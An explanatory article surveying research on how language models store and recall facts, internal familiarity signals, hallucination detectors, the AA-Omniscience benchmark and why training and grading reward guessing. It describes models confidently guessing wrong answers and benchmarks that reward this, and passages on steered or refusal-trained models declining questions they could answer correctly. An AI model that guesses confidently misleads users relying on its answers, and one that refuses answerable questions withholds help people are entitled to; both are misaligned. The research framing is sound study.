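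A better check would use Wikipedia articles about events after a model's training ended, much as Cooper and colleagues used new novels to rule out lucky recitation. Suppose that the model guessed a share r of those correctly. If it always completes the facts it has stored, and s is the share stored, then the share that counts as encoded is

e = s + (1 − s)·r, so s = (e − r) / (1 − r).

For GPT-5, e is 0.953. If r were 20%, s would be 94%. Even if r were 50%, s would be about 91%, and guesses would account for at most 5 of the 34 points between what GPT-5 encodes and what it recalls directly. The smallest Gemma model completed only 14% of the passages, which also suggests that most passages don't give the answer away, although a bigger model guesses better.

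The main finding therefore holds despite the objection. But the test can't show which of the encoded facts were guesses, and a model that reported on its own memory would have to make that distinction correctly for each fact.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall fails most on obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth, but it directly recalls only 63% of the encoded facts in the first group, compared with 85% in the second. Rewording a question made no significant difference for any model, but reversing it did.

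Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this second weakness in *The Reversal Curse*, which reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". For their test, which *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes, they randomly paired invented names with invented descriptions and trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When prompted with the description, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

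Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because so many facts are rare. They propose also training on each text backwards, keeping names intact. The training objective matters too. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero.

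The effect is milder in WikiProfile. GPT-5 directly recalls 83% of the facts it encodes when the question follows the original order and 74% when it reverses that order. In the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to retrieve it in one.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The options in a reversed question include the band's name, so a model can start from "Love and Money" and check whether it leads to Paterson, the direction it learned. Picking the right option shows that the link exists, but not that the model can follow it in both directions. The result does resemble Hart's feeling of knowing, because the model can recognize an answer it couldn't produce.

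### Remembering and working out

A model with the profile *inference without encoding* fails to complete the passage but answers all four questions after thinking. Calderon and colleagues give the example of the band Oasis, who played their first concert at the Boardwalk club. A model might have stored only that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there that booked new bands. It could then infer the venue from these facts, which would be a correct reconstruction, like working out the volume number of Hart's article.

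The profile is rare, covering about 17 facts for GPT-5 and about 70 for the smaller GPT-5-mini. Some of these may be stored facts that the passage tasks missed. Calderon and colleagues consider the profile unreliable and warn that depending on it may encourage hallucination.

However, these counts leave out many possible reconstructions. If a model completes the Boardwalk passage, fails the direct question, and then gets it right after thinking about Manchester clubs, the fact counts as recalled. The completion shows that the model had stored the fact, but the model may still have worked out its final answer rather than recalled it.

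Calderon and colleagues believe that thinking mostly helps models recall facts rather than infer them. It recovers at least 40% of the encoded facts that models can't reach directly, but less than 20% of the facts that aren't encoded. It also makes correct answers more consistent across the eight attempts, so it isn't just producing more varied guesses. In addition, each question needs only one fact. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that none of this rules out inference, since a model that lacks a fact probably also lacks the related facts needed to infer it.

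In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced everything that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written while thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On a set of 1,000 short factual questions, accuracy was 26.2% with this filler, compared with 20.6% with thinking switched off. The filler contains no premises to reason from, so some of the benefit of thinking comes from extra computation alone. The gain from filler peaked at around 2,000 tokens and never matched the gain from real thinking.

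They then listed the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave the answer, and gave the model the list with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the benefit, measured by whether at least one of several attempts was right, so the content of the thinking matters too. But a list of facts about Manchester clubs could help the model recall the Boardwalk or give it evidence for a good guess, and the experiment doesn't show which happened. When the model invented some of the facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

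Training may blur the distinction further. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't use thinking for recall as well as they could, and that rewarding correct answers through reinforcement learning improves this. The paper notes that reasoning for recall only has to bring out the memory, so it need not be deductive or even readable. A model trained this way might write a convincing series of recollections because such text tends to precede correct answers, and reading it wouldn't show how the model reached a particular answer.

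### What one correct token can repair

Psychologists often help someone with a word on the tip of their tongue by giving its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, did the equivalent with 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They started the model's response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. They counted only answers of two or more tokens, so the cue was never the whole answer.

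The cue repaired 22% to 49% of the errors, depending on the model, and at least 40% in all but the three weakest models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue repaired about the same share of them. The cue had to be the correct token, since a random token lowered accuracy by 23 points on average, and a plausible but wrong one also lowered it in the two models where the researchers tried this.

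But a cue also gives away information. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with P can say "Paris" without having known it. Sok and colleagues therefore ran a "crossed-cue control" on four of the models. They used questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely choices, and paired questions that called for the same type of answer. They ran each question once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's answer. They also matched the two tokens by the probability the model assigned them beforehand, so the wrong cue was about as plausible as the right one.

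Both cues usually changed the answer, and at similar rates, so a changed answer isn't evidence of memory. But the models continued more confidently after the correct token than after the wrong one in 60–67% of the questions, where chance is 50%. That is good evidence that the models have some relevant knowledge beyond the cue, but it is far too weak to identify which answers they have stored. The extra confidence needn't come from a stored answer, since a model that only associates the 1900 Games with France would also continue "P" more confidently than "L".

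Sok and colleagues also point out that Llama 3.1 8B got 77% of the repaired errors right in at least one of 16 attempts with reasoning, compared with 59% of all its errors. They treat success in those attempts as a sign that the model has encoded the fact, a criterion they credit to Calderon and colleagues. But the WikiProfile test for encoding excludes thinking, because a model can use it to work out an answer it hasn't stored, so the overlap shows only that the model can reach these answers.

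Two of their results bear on whether a model could notice the problem itself. In all 16 models, the spread of probabilities at the first answer token helped predict whether the answer would be right (AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85), so there is some warning before the model prints anything. Finding the right answer is harder. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters, the results included the correct answer for two-thirds of the questions, but the model was usually more confident when continuing its own wrong start.

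### Answers that a model ranks first and never gives

Anyone can calculate confidence from a model's output probabilities. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether the hidden states contain more information. They score possible answers to a question and define knowledge of the fact by K, the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. K is close to an AUROC for a single question.

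The score can be external, such as the probability that the model produces the answer, or the probability that it prints "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also be internal, computed by a probe from the model's hidden states. If the internal score gives a higher average K than every external one, the model has *hidden knowledge*.

The researchers tested three open models of seven to nine billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and drew 1,000 answers to each question. K was higher with the probe in all three models, by a relative average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong, so the researchers added the correct one by hand. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one, although none of the model's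 1,000 answers had been correct.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that such facts may only be hard to reach, and that the model could retrieve them with the right context. Part of the gap may also come from the probe itself. It was trained on about 2,000 other questions on the same four relations, so it may have learned what correct answers to such questions generally look like, as the FictionalQA models seem to have done for events they weren't trained on.

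Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers gave a 12% relative improvement in accuracy over greedy decoding. Gekhman and colleagues estimate that a further 40% improvement is out of reach because the model never produces the correct answers the probe would have chosen.

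## Recognizing a name: internal signals of familiarity and where they mislead

A probe that scores finished answers works only after the model has answered. Models also compute a simpler signal earlier, while processing the question, that indicates whether the name in it is familiar. Researchers have found this signal in several models and used it to switch refusals on and off. People can easily mistake it for a sign that the model has stored the answer.

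### How a sparse autoencoder finds a feature

The individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret because each one helps to represent many things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small neural network that rewrites a hidden state as the sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or *feature*, is a direction, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses a dictionary of 32,768 features for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and approximates each hidden state of 2,048 numbers with 50 features.

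The network works in two steps. Its encoder computes a strength for every feature and sets the weak ones to zero. Its decoder multiplies the direction of each remaining feature by its strength and adds up the results. The autoencoders that Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used in *Do I Know This Entity?* learned to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·k,

where x is the hidden state, x̂ is the rebuilt version, k is the number of active features and λ is the penalty for each one. Suppose a hidden state is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions rebuild the state exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, but the third does so alone with a strength of 5. That costs λ instead of 2λ, so training favors it.

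The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so researchers work out what each one represents by looking at which texts activate it. To test whether the model uses a feature, they can *steer* the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden state while the model runs. For example, adding two units of (1, 0) to a hidden state of (3, 4) gives (5, 4), which the later layers then process.

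### Known and unknown names in Gemma

Ferrando and colleagues studied the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They had the models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

For each feature, they took the share of known names that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown names that did. A feature that fires on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They ranked features by their worst score across the four kinds of name, so a feature that only recognized athletes would rank low. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, one feature fires on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another fires on the altered names "Michael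 Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers then steered the chat version of the smaller model, which already refused some questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature raised refusals to almost 100%, and the model even declined a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature lowered refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

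The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, and adding vectors that large could disturb a model in ways that have little to do with its normal operation. Refusals dropped sharply when the researchers altered the weights so that nothing could write to the unknown-name feature's direction, which is better evidence that the model ordinarily uses this feature.

The autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, before chat training. Ferrando and colleagues think that chat training reused an existing signal. They found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B, although steering had weaker effects in Llama and in the larger Gemma model.

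The unknown-name feature also affects recall. When the model answers a question about a person, some attention heads in the later layers copy facts from the position of the name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the feature made them attend less to known names too. If the feature activates by mistake on a name that appeared in the training data, it could therefore contribute to the kind of recall failure that WikiProfile measures, where the fact is in the weights but the model doesn't produce it.

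### A refusal that a familiar name switches off

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The researchers traced how features influence one another between the question and the first words of the answer. They found a group of "can't answer" features that is active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the first group and let the model answer.

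When the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the known-entity features activate and the model answers "Basketball". When the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, nothing suppresses the model's default of declining to answer, and it replies that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

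Anthropic reports that the same error occurs without any intervention when the model recognizes a name but knows little else about the person. When researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Several known-entity features were weakly active, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without any features being suppressed.

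The Karpathy answer is harder to catch than an invented title because the paper exists, so a reader who checked only that would find no error. It also shows the mechanism's limits, since a familiar name switches off the refusal before the model has established that it can supply the particular fact the user wants.

The tracing method captures only part of the model's computation. In one test that didn't fit the account, activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan.

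### Models that answer by default

Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after its training data ended. The model got 235 right and 402 wrong, and declined 147. It declined only questions about the later events, nearly all of which mention a year. It declined none of the questions about obscure facts and got about two-thirds of them wrong.

This model seems to answer by default and to refuse because of a recent date rather than an unfamiliar name. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Gemma and Claude, declining 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei attributes the difference to the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

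Kazei also steered Qwen towards refusal on 30 questions that it had answered wrongly. Nearly all the responses then opened with refusal wording, usually "As...", but only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Supplying the opening words without changing the model's hidden states had about the same effect, so the steering seems to do little more than choose the first word. Steering away from refusal turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers but left 93% of right answers intact. The signal therefore affects whether Qwen starts to answer, but whether the answer is right still depends on whether Qwen has the fact.

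Kazei found no feature in the autoencoder's dictionary that marked invented answers in general. This is weak evidence that no such signal exists, because the search covered one dictionary at one layer, and that dictionary captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states.

### Wrong answers about familiar subjects

The Karpathy error raises the question of how often familiarity leads to wrong answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides errors by whether they depend on the subject of the question. In an *associated hallucination*, the model uses a real association with the subject but gets the answer wrong. In the paper's example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". In an *unassociated hallucination*, the model has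 no information about the subject and gives a merely plausible answer, such as saying that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

The paper's example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is wrong. He taught law there, but went to college and law school in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Such a mistake can be convincing because it names a city associated with him.

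The actual data were 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name, so that the model had to continue without drawing on them. They then measured how far its output probabilities moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and M is their average,

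JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P·log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·log₂(Q/M).

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose Chicago and Portland are the only possible answers, and blocking Obama's name changes their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is about 0.28. If blocking Brenda Johnston's name changes them from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.45 and 0.55, the divergence is about 0.002.

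Errors counted as associated if their divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. A second model, Mistral-7B, gave similar results throughout.

Because the labels depend on attention to the name, correct answers and associated errors were bound to be similar in that respect. Cheang and colleagues therefore also damaged the hidden states of the name and of the last token directly. This affected correct answers and associated errors in similar ways, and unassociated errors much less. They also compared the hidden states of different prompts in the same group. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and for associated errors but was still about 0.5 for unassociated errors.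 This is probably because an unfamiliar name adds little to what all the prompts share.

They then tested five ways of detecting errors. The table shows the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers in LLaMA-3-8B.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
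| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

All five work well on unassociated errors. On associated errors, the probes (the first three rows) are only somewhat better than guessing, and the other two are no better than guessing. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed also worked less well on associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.84 on unassociated ones.

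In the last row, page views, which anyone can look up without access to the model, detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the best probe. This matters for any claim that models have privileged access to their own memory, because much of what the probes pick up may be how famous the subject is.

### What familiarity can and can't filter out

Cheang and colleagues also divided the subjects into three groups by page views. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors, 5% were correct and 1% were associated errors. Among the most popular, 34% were unassociated errors, 52% were correct and 14% were associated errors. So associated errors are most common for the subjects people are most likely to ask about.

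These figures set an upper limit on what a pure familiarity signal can do. The model answered 29% of all prompts correctly. A perfect detector of unassociated errors would remove 7,381 wrong answers and leave 4,912 answers, 3,506 of them right, raising accuracy to 71%. The remaining errors would all rely on the subject at least as heavily as a typical correct answer does.

Training a model to refuse runs into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new prompts, it declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors and 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of the prompts it had previously answered correctly. In a separate run that used associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new prompts that had produced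 such errors.

If the refusal rates from the first run held for the full set of prompts, the model would answer about 4,800 of them and get 51% right, a large improvement. But associated errors would make up 43% of the remaining mistakes, up from 16% before training. A user would see far fewer errors, but a larger share of them would concern familiar subjects and be hard for the model to detect.

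Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something from its weights, and carry much less information about whether the result is true. That seems right for these models, but a correct answer in this experiment may be either a stored fact or an association that happened to be right. For example, if a model guesses that a famous actor's spouse is another actor who often appears in the same articles, the guess will sometimes be correct and count as factual recall. The experiment therefore shows that errors based on association resemble correct answers, but it doesn't test whether stored facts differ internally from lucky associations. Testing that would require knowing what the model had learned about each person.

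### Planting a misleading association

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) controlled how strongly surnames predicted other attributes. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, a university, an employer and other attributes, and trained small models on half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute linked to it. Otherwise, the attribute was random.

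At ρ = 0, the surname gives no information about the linked attribute, so a model can only answer correctly about people who appeared in its training data. At ρ = 0.9, it can use the surname to guess the attribute correctly for about 90% of people who didn't appear there. Confidence in such a guess is justified, but doesn't show that the model has stored anything about the person.

Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but all of them, including probes on the hidden states and measures based on output probabilities, became much less accurate as ρ rose. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as ρ rose. Models with a billion weights had the same trouble as models with 100 million. The models also became worse at recalling facts about people they had trained on, possibly because training puts less pressure on a model to store each person's details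 when the surname usually gives the answer.

Wang and colleagues also analyzed a simplified mathematical model in which any method that generalizes well from its training examples has to use the correlation, so it will also be confident about some cases it has never seen. Detection is trivial for a method that only memorizes its examples, because it has no basis for answering a new case, but such a method hardly generalizes. So the ability that lets a language model guess well also makes it hard to tell which of its answers are guesses.

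To look for the same effect in larger models, the researchers used SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. They measured how often a name in the question and a name in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia article, dividing the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention at least one. If one name appears in 100 articles, another in 60, and both in 40, the overlap is 40/120, or 0.33.

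For two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, detection became steadily worse as the overlap rose, and most methods were barely better than guessing in the group with the highest overlap. GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 also became more confident and more consistent as the overlap rose, including on wrong answers. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the hidden states of GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, so it is unknown from this experiment whether a probe could do better on those models.

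### Is there a separate signal of correctness?

Other studies report that hidden states do contain information about correctness. Orgad and colleagues argue this in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, and Cheang and colleagues based their last-token detector on that work. That detector was the best of the five, but its AUROC on associated errors was only 0.69.

In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) found that Gemma 2 2B got at least one fact right and at least one wrong for 1,865 of the 3,669 subjects in their data. The work on known names misses this variation because it treats each subject as a whole as known or unknown. Tamoyan et al. therefore labeled individual facts and trained probes on the hidden state just before the answer. The probes reached an average AUROC of about 0.90 on new examples.

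Their labels don't correspond exactly to right and wrong answers, though. A fact counted as known if more of the correct answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely choices than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse was true. This compares facts the model is at least close to producing with facts it is very far from producing, and leaves out the cases in between. In the Obama example, Honolulu could easily be among the 500 most likely tokens while the model prints "Chicago", and the fact would count as known.

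Tamoyan and colleagues removed templates whose phrasing revealed the label, and showed that the signal survives small changes to the prompt. Putting the name in quotation marks lowered the probe's accuracy only from 82% to about 80%. But accuracy fell to 65% when they first gave the model other facts about the same subject. They suggest that the extra context dilutes the signal. Alternatively, the probe may partly detect familiarity, which the added facts increase whether or not the model has stored the fact being tested.

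They also compared the probe with random guessing, which is easy to beat. A rule based only on the kind of fact requested might also do well, since the digits of a release year are much more likely to be among the top 500 tokens than a particular director's surname. Testing the probe on pairs of equally difficult facts about the same subject would be more convincing.

Kazei used a stricter comparison, testing the probe against classifiers given only the question's wording, its topic and, in one version, a difficulty label. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correct answers at most about three percentage points better than the best of these classifiers, which is within the noise. On PopQA, a public set of factual questions, the probe's advantage was about 4 points for Qwen but 25 for Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the advantage for Llama remained when Kazei left out refusals, and when a probe trained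 on one set of questions was tested on another. Size doesn't seem to explain the gap, because a Qwen model larger than this Llama did little better than the smaller Qwen.

Kazei points to a stage in Llama 3's training that taught the model to decline questions it had answered confidently and wrongly. If that explains Llama's advantage, developers may be able to strengthen such a signal through training. But a classifier that sees only the question's words has no good way to tell a famous name from an obscure one, so some of the advantage may again come from familiarity with the name.

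Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) also used sparse autoencoders in *HalluSAE*. They selected 100 features in Gemma 2 9B that push the output towards a wrong answer and away from the right one, and trained a classifier on them. They balanced their main dataset for length, difficulty and type of error, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting long answers or hard questions. Its AUROC was 0.93 on that dataset and 0.80 on a different one, TriviaQA. An older detector that reads ordinary hidden states scored 0.84 and 0.79, so the sparse features helped much less outside the main dataset.

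One feature that Chen and colleagues examined fires when the model confuses Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein. These look like associated errors, so some associated errors may be detectable, at least when a model repeats the same kind of mistake.

None of these three studies reports separate scores for associated and unassociated errors, so a detector can score well overall while doing no better than chance on associated errors. In Cheang and colleagues' data, 84% of LLaMA's errors were unassociated. A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 on those and 0.50 (chance) on the associated errors would score 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.50, or about 0.86 overall.

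## Answering or abstaining: what the AA-Omniscience test measures

A model's internal signal that it doesn't know a fact helps users only if the model acts on it, most simply by declining to answer. Researchers can count refusals even in commercial models whose hidden states they can't inspect. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, counts them in a test described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The original version had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities.

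### Questions and grades

A program built on GPT-5 drafted the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or dropped the bad ones. For example, it turned "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" into a question about JavaScript that makes sense without the source page. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed. Outside law, the questions avoid publishing details and page numbers, so the volume number of Hart's article wouldn't qualify. The test therefore shows little about invented citations.

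The model gets no documents or search tools. It is instructed to give only the answer and told that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. A second model grades the response. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If a model answers that it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the response also counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is right.

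If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a),

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a),

index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the share of questions answered wrongly among those the model did not get right, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 70%. It answers about 22 of the other 32 questions wrongly, so its index is about 68 − 22 = 46. About three-quarters of the answers it gives are right.

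MiniCPM5-1B is the opposite case. In September 2026 it had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. A model with about a billion weights can't know many answers at this level, so it must have declined almost every question. A model that got one question in 100 right and one wrong, and declined the other 98, would have a hallucination rate of 1/99, or about 1%, and an index of 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always declined would also score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models they tested.

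The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Its rate is 20%, because 10 of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly were wrong answers. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, the rate rises to 33%, or 10 out of 30. The index is the better guide here, because it rises from 40 to 60.

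### Version 1.1 and the current scores

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. It also renamed the index the Net Score but kept the formula. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new questions, while Claude Fable 5.1 went from 43 to 46, but these differences don't show that any model got better or worse.

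Progress within the first version is easier to interpret. The best score rose from 4.8 in November 2025, when only three models scored above zero, to 44 in September 2026. Artificial Analysis changed the grading model twice during that period, but those changes are unlikely to explain much of the 39-point rise.

The next table gives scores from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard as of November 1, 2026. Entries marked "about" or "at most" are calculated from the published figures, using the fact that the Net Score equals the accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers.

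| Model and setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | about 59% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | at most 66% | at most 57% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | about 70% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | at most 49% | 4% | at most 46 |

Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 as a November release, so these scores predate it.

Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon are only about nine points apart in accuracy, but Fable's hallucination rate is roughly six times as high. There were similar gaps when the test launched. According to Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48%.

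### What the gap shows

Two models can differ this much even if they know the same things. Suppose each has a 95% chance of being right on 600 questions and a 30% chance on another 400, and each can tell the two groups apart. One answers everything and gets 690 right and 310 wrong, for a hallucination rate of 100% and a Net Score of 38. The other declines the 400 hard questions and gets 570 right and 30 wrong, for a rate of 7% and a Net Score of 54. The first model looks more knowledgeable because 120 of its guesses on the hard questions were right.

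Fable 5.1 and Carbon fit this pattern. Per 100 questions, Fable gets about nine more right than Carbon and 17 or 18 more wrong. If the two models knew the same things, Fable's extra answers would be guesses that succeed about a third of the time. The scores don't establish that they do, but the gap is what we would expect if Fable were simply more willing to guess. The prompt doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it answers, so developers may also have trained their models to treat the same instruction differently.

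Carbon's figures show some ability to tell which questions it would get wrong. It is right on about 93% of the questions it attempts. If it declined at random, it would also get about 93% of the declined questions right when forced to answer, and so about 93% of the whole test. That is hard to believe, because no model gets more than 68% of the whole test right. However, Carbon might do this without consulting its memory, just by declining questions that look obscure. In the experiment by Cheang and colleagues, Wikipedia page views alone could predict most of LLaMA's errors.

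To measure this ability properly, Artificial Analysis would need a confidence score for every question, from which it could calculate an AUROC. The published rates describe only one point on each model's trade-off between answering and declining.

The test can show even less about where an answer came from. A model could reach a Net Score of 100 without being able to identify how it arrived at any of its answers, because it gets the same point for a heating value it has stored, one it worked out from related figures, and one it guessed correctly. It also gets the same zero for declining a question whether it never learned the fact or has encoded it but can't retrieve it.

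### Why a base model makes things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that the first stage of training makes such errors likely and that later training rewards them.

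The first half of the argument compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Take a mixture in which half the statements are true and half are random plausible errors. Any model can sort this mixture by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 · (error rate when sorting) − V/E − δ,

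where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration: it is the difference between how often the model's own output and the training text pass the 1/E cutoff. They argue that ordinary training on text keeps δ small. If a person's birthday never appeared in training, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so the model can't sort statements about it better than a coin flip. Twice 50% is 100%, so when the model writes a date for that person, it will almost always be wrong.

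The frequency of such unseen facts can be estimated from the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, called *singletons*. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample of text belong to people whose birthday appears only once, there is about a one-in-five chance that the next birthday will belong to someone whose birthday hasn't appeared before. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and Kalai and Vempala connected it to hallucination in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A calibrated base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

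The exact bound is the share of singletons minus 2/E, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N and δ, where N is the number of training examples. With 20% singletons and δ near zero, the bound is about 8% for a million birthdays and 18% for 100 million. It depends on the facts the model has never seen, and singletons are only a way of counting those, so even a model that stored every fact perfectly after a single exposure could not get below the bound.

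The proof assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so a model can't infer one from another. That holds for birthdays, but a model may be able to work out the venue of a band's first concert. The proof also explains few of the errors on well-documented subjects, because GPT-5, for example, had stored most of the WikiProfile facts that it couldn't recall.

The floor also does not make hallucination inevitable after further training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions and responded "I don't know" to everything else. It would not be calibrated in the sense of the proof, because its output would no longer resemble the training text. A developer can likewise give up this calibration to avoid hallucinations by training a base model to decline to answer.

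### Why the guessing continues

The second half of the argument is that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by declining, so it scores higher if it always guesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its scoring guide might still rate a hallucinated answer higher.

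They think that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 0 for "I don't know". If the chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if q is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2, which would put the break-even point at 67%.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should decline.

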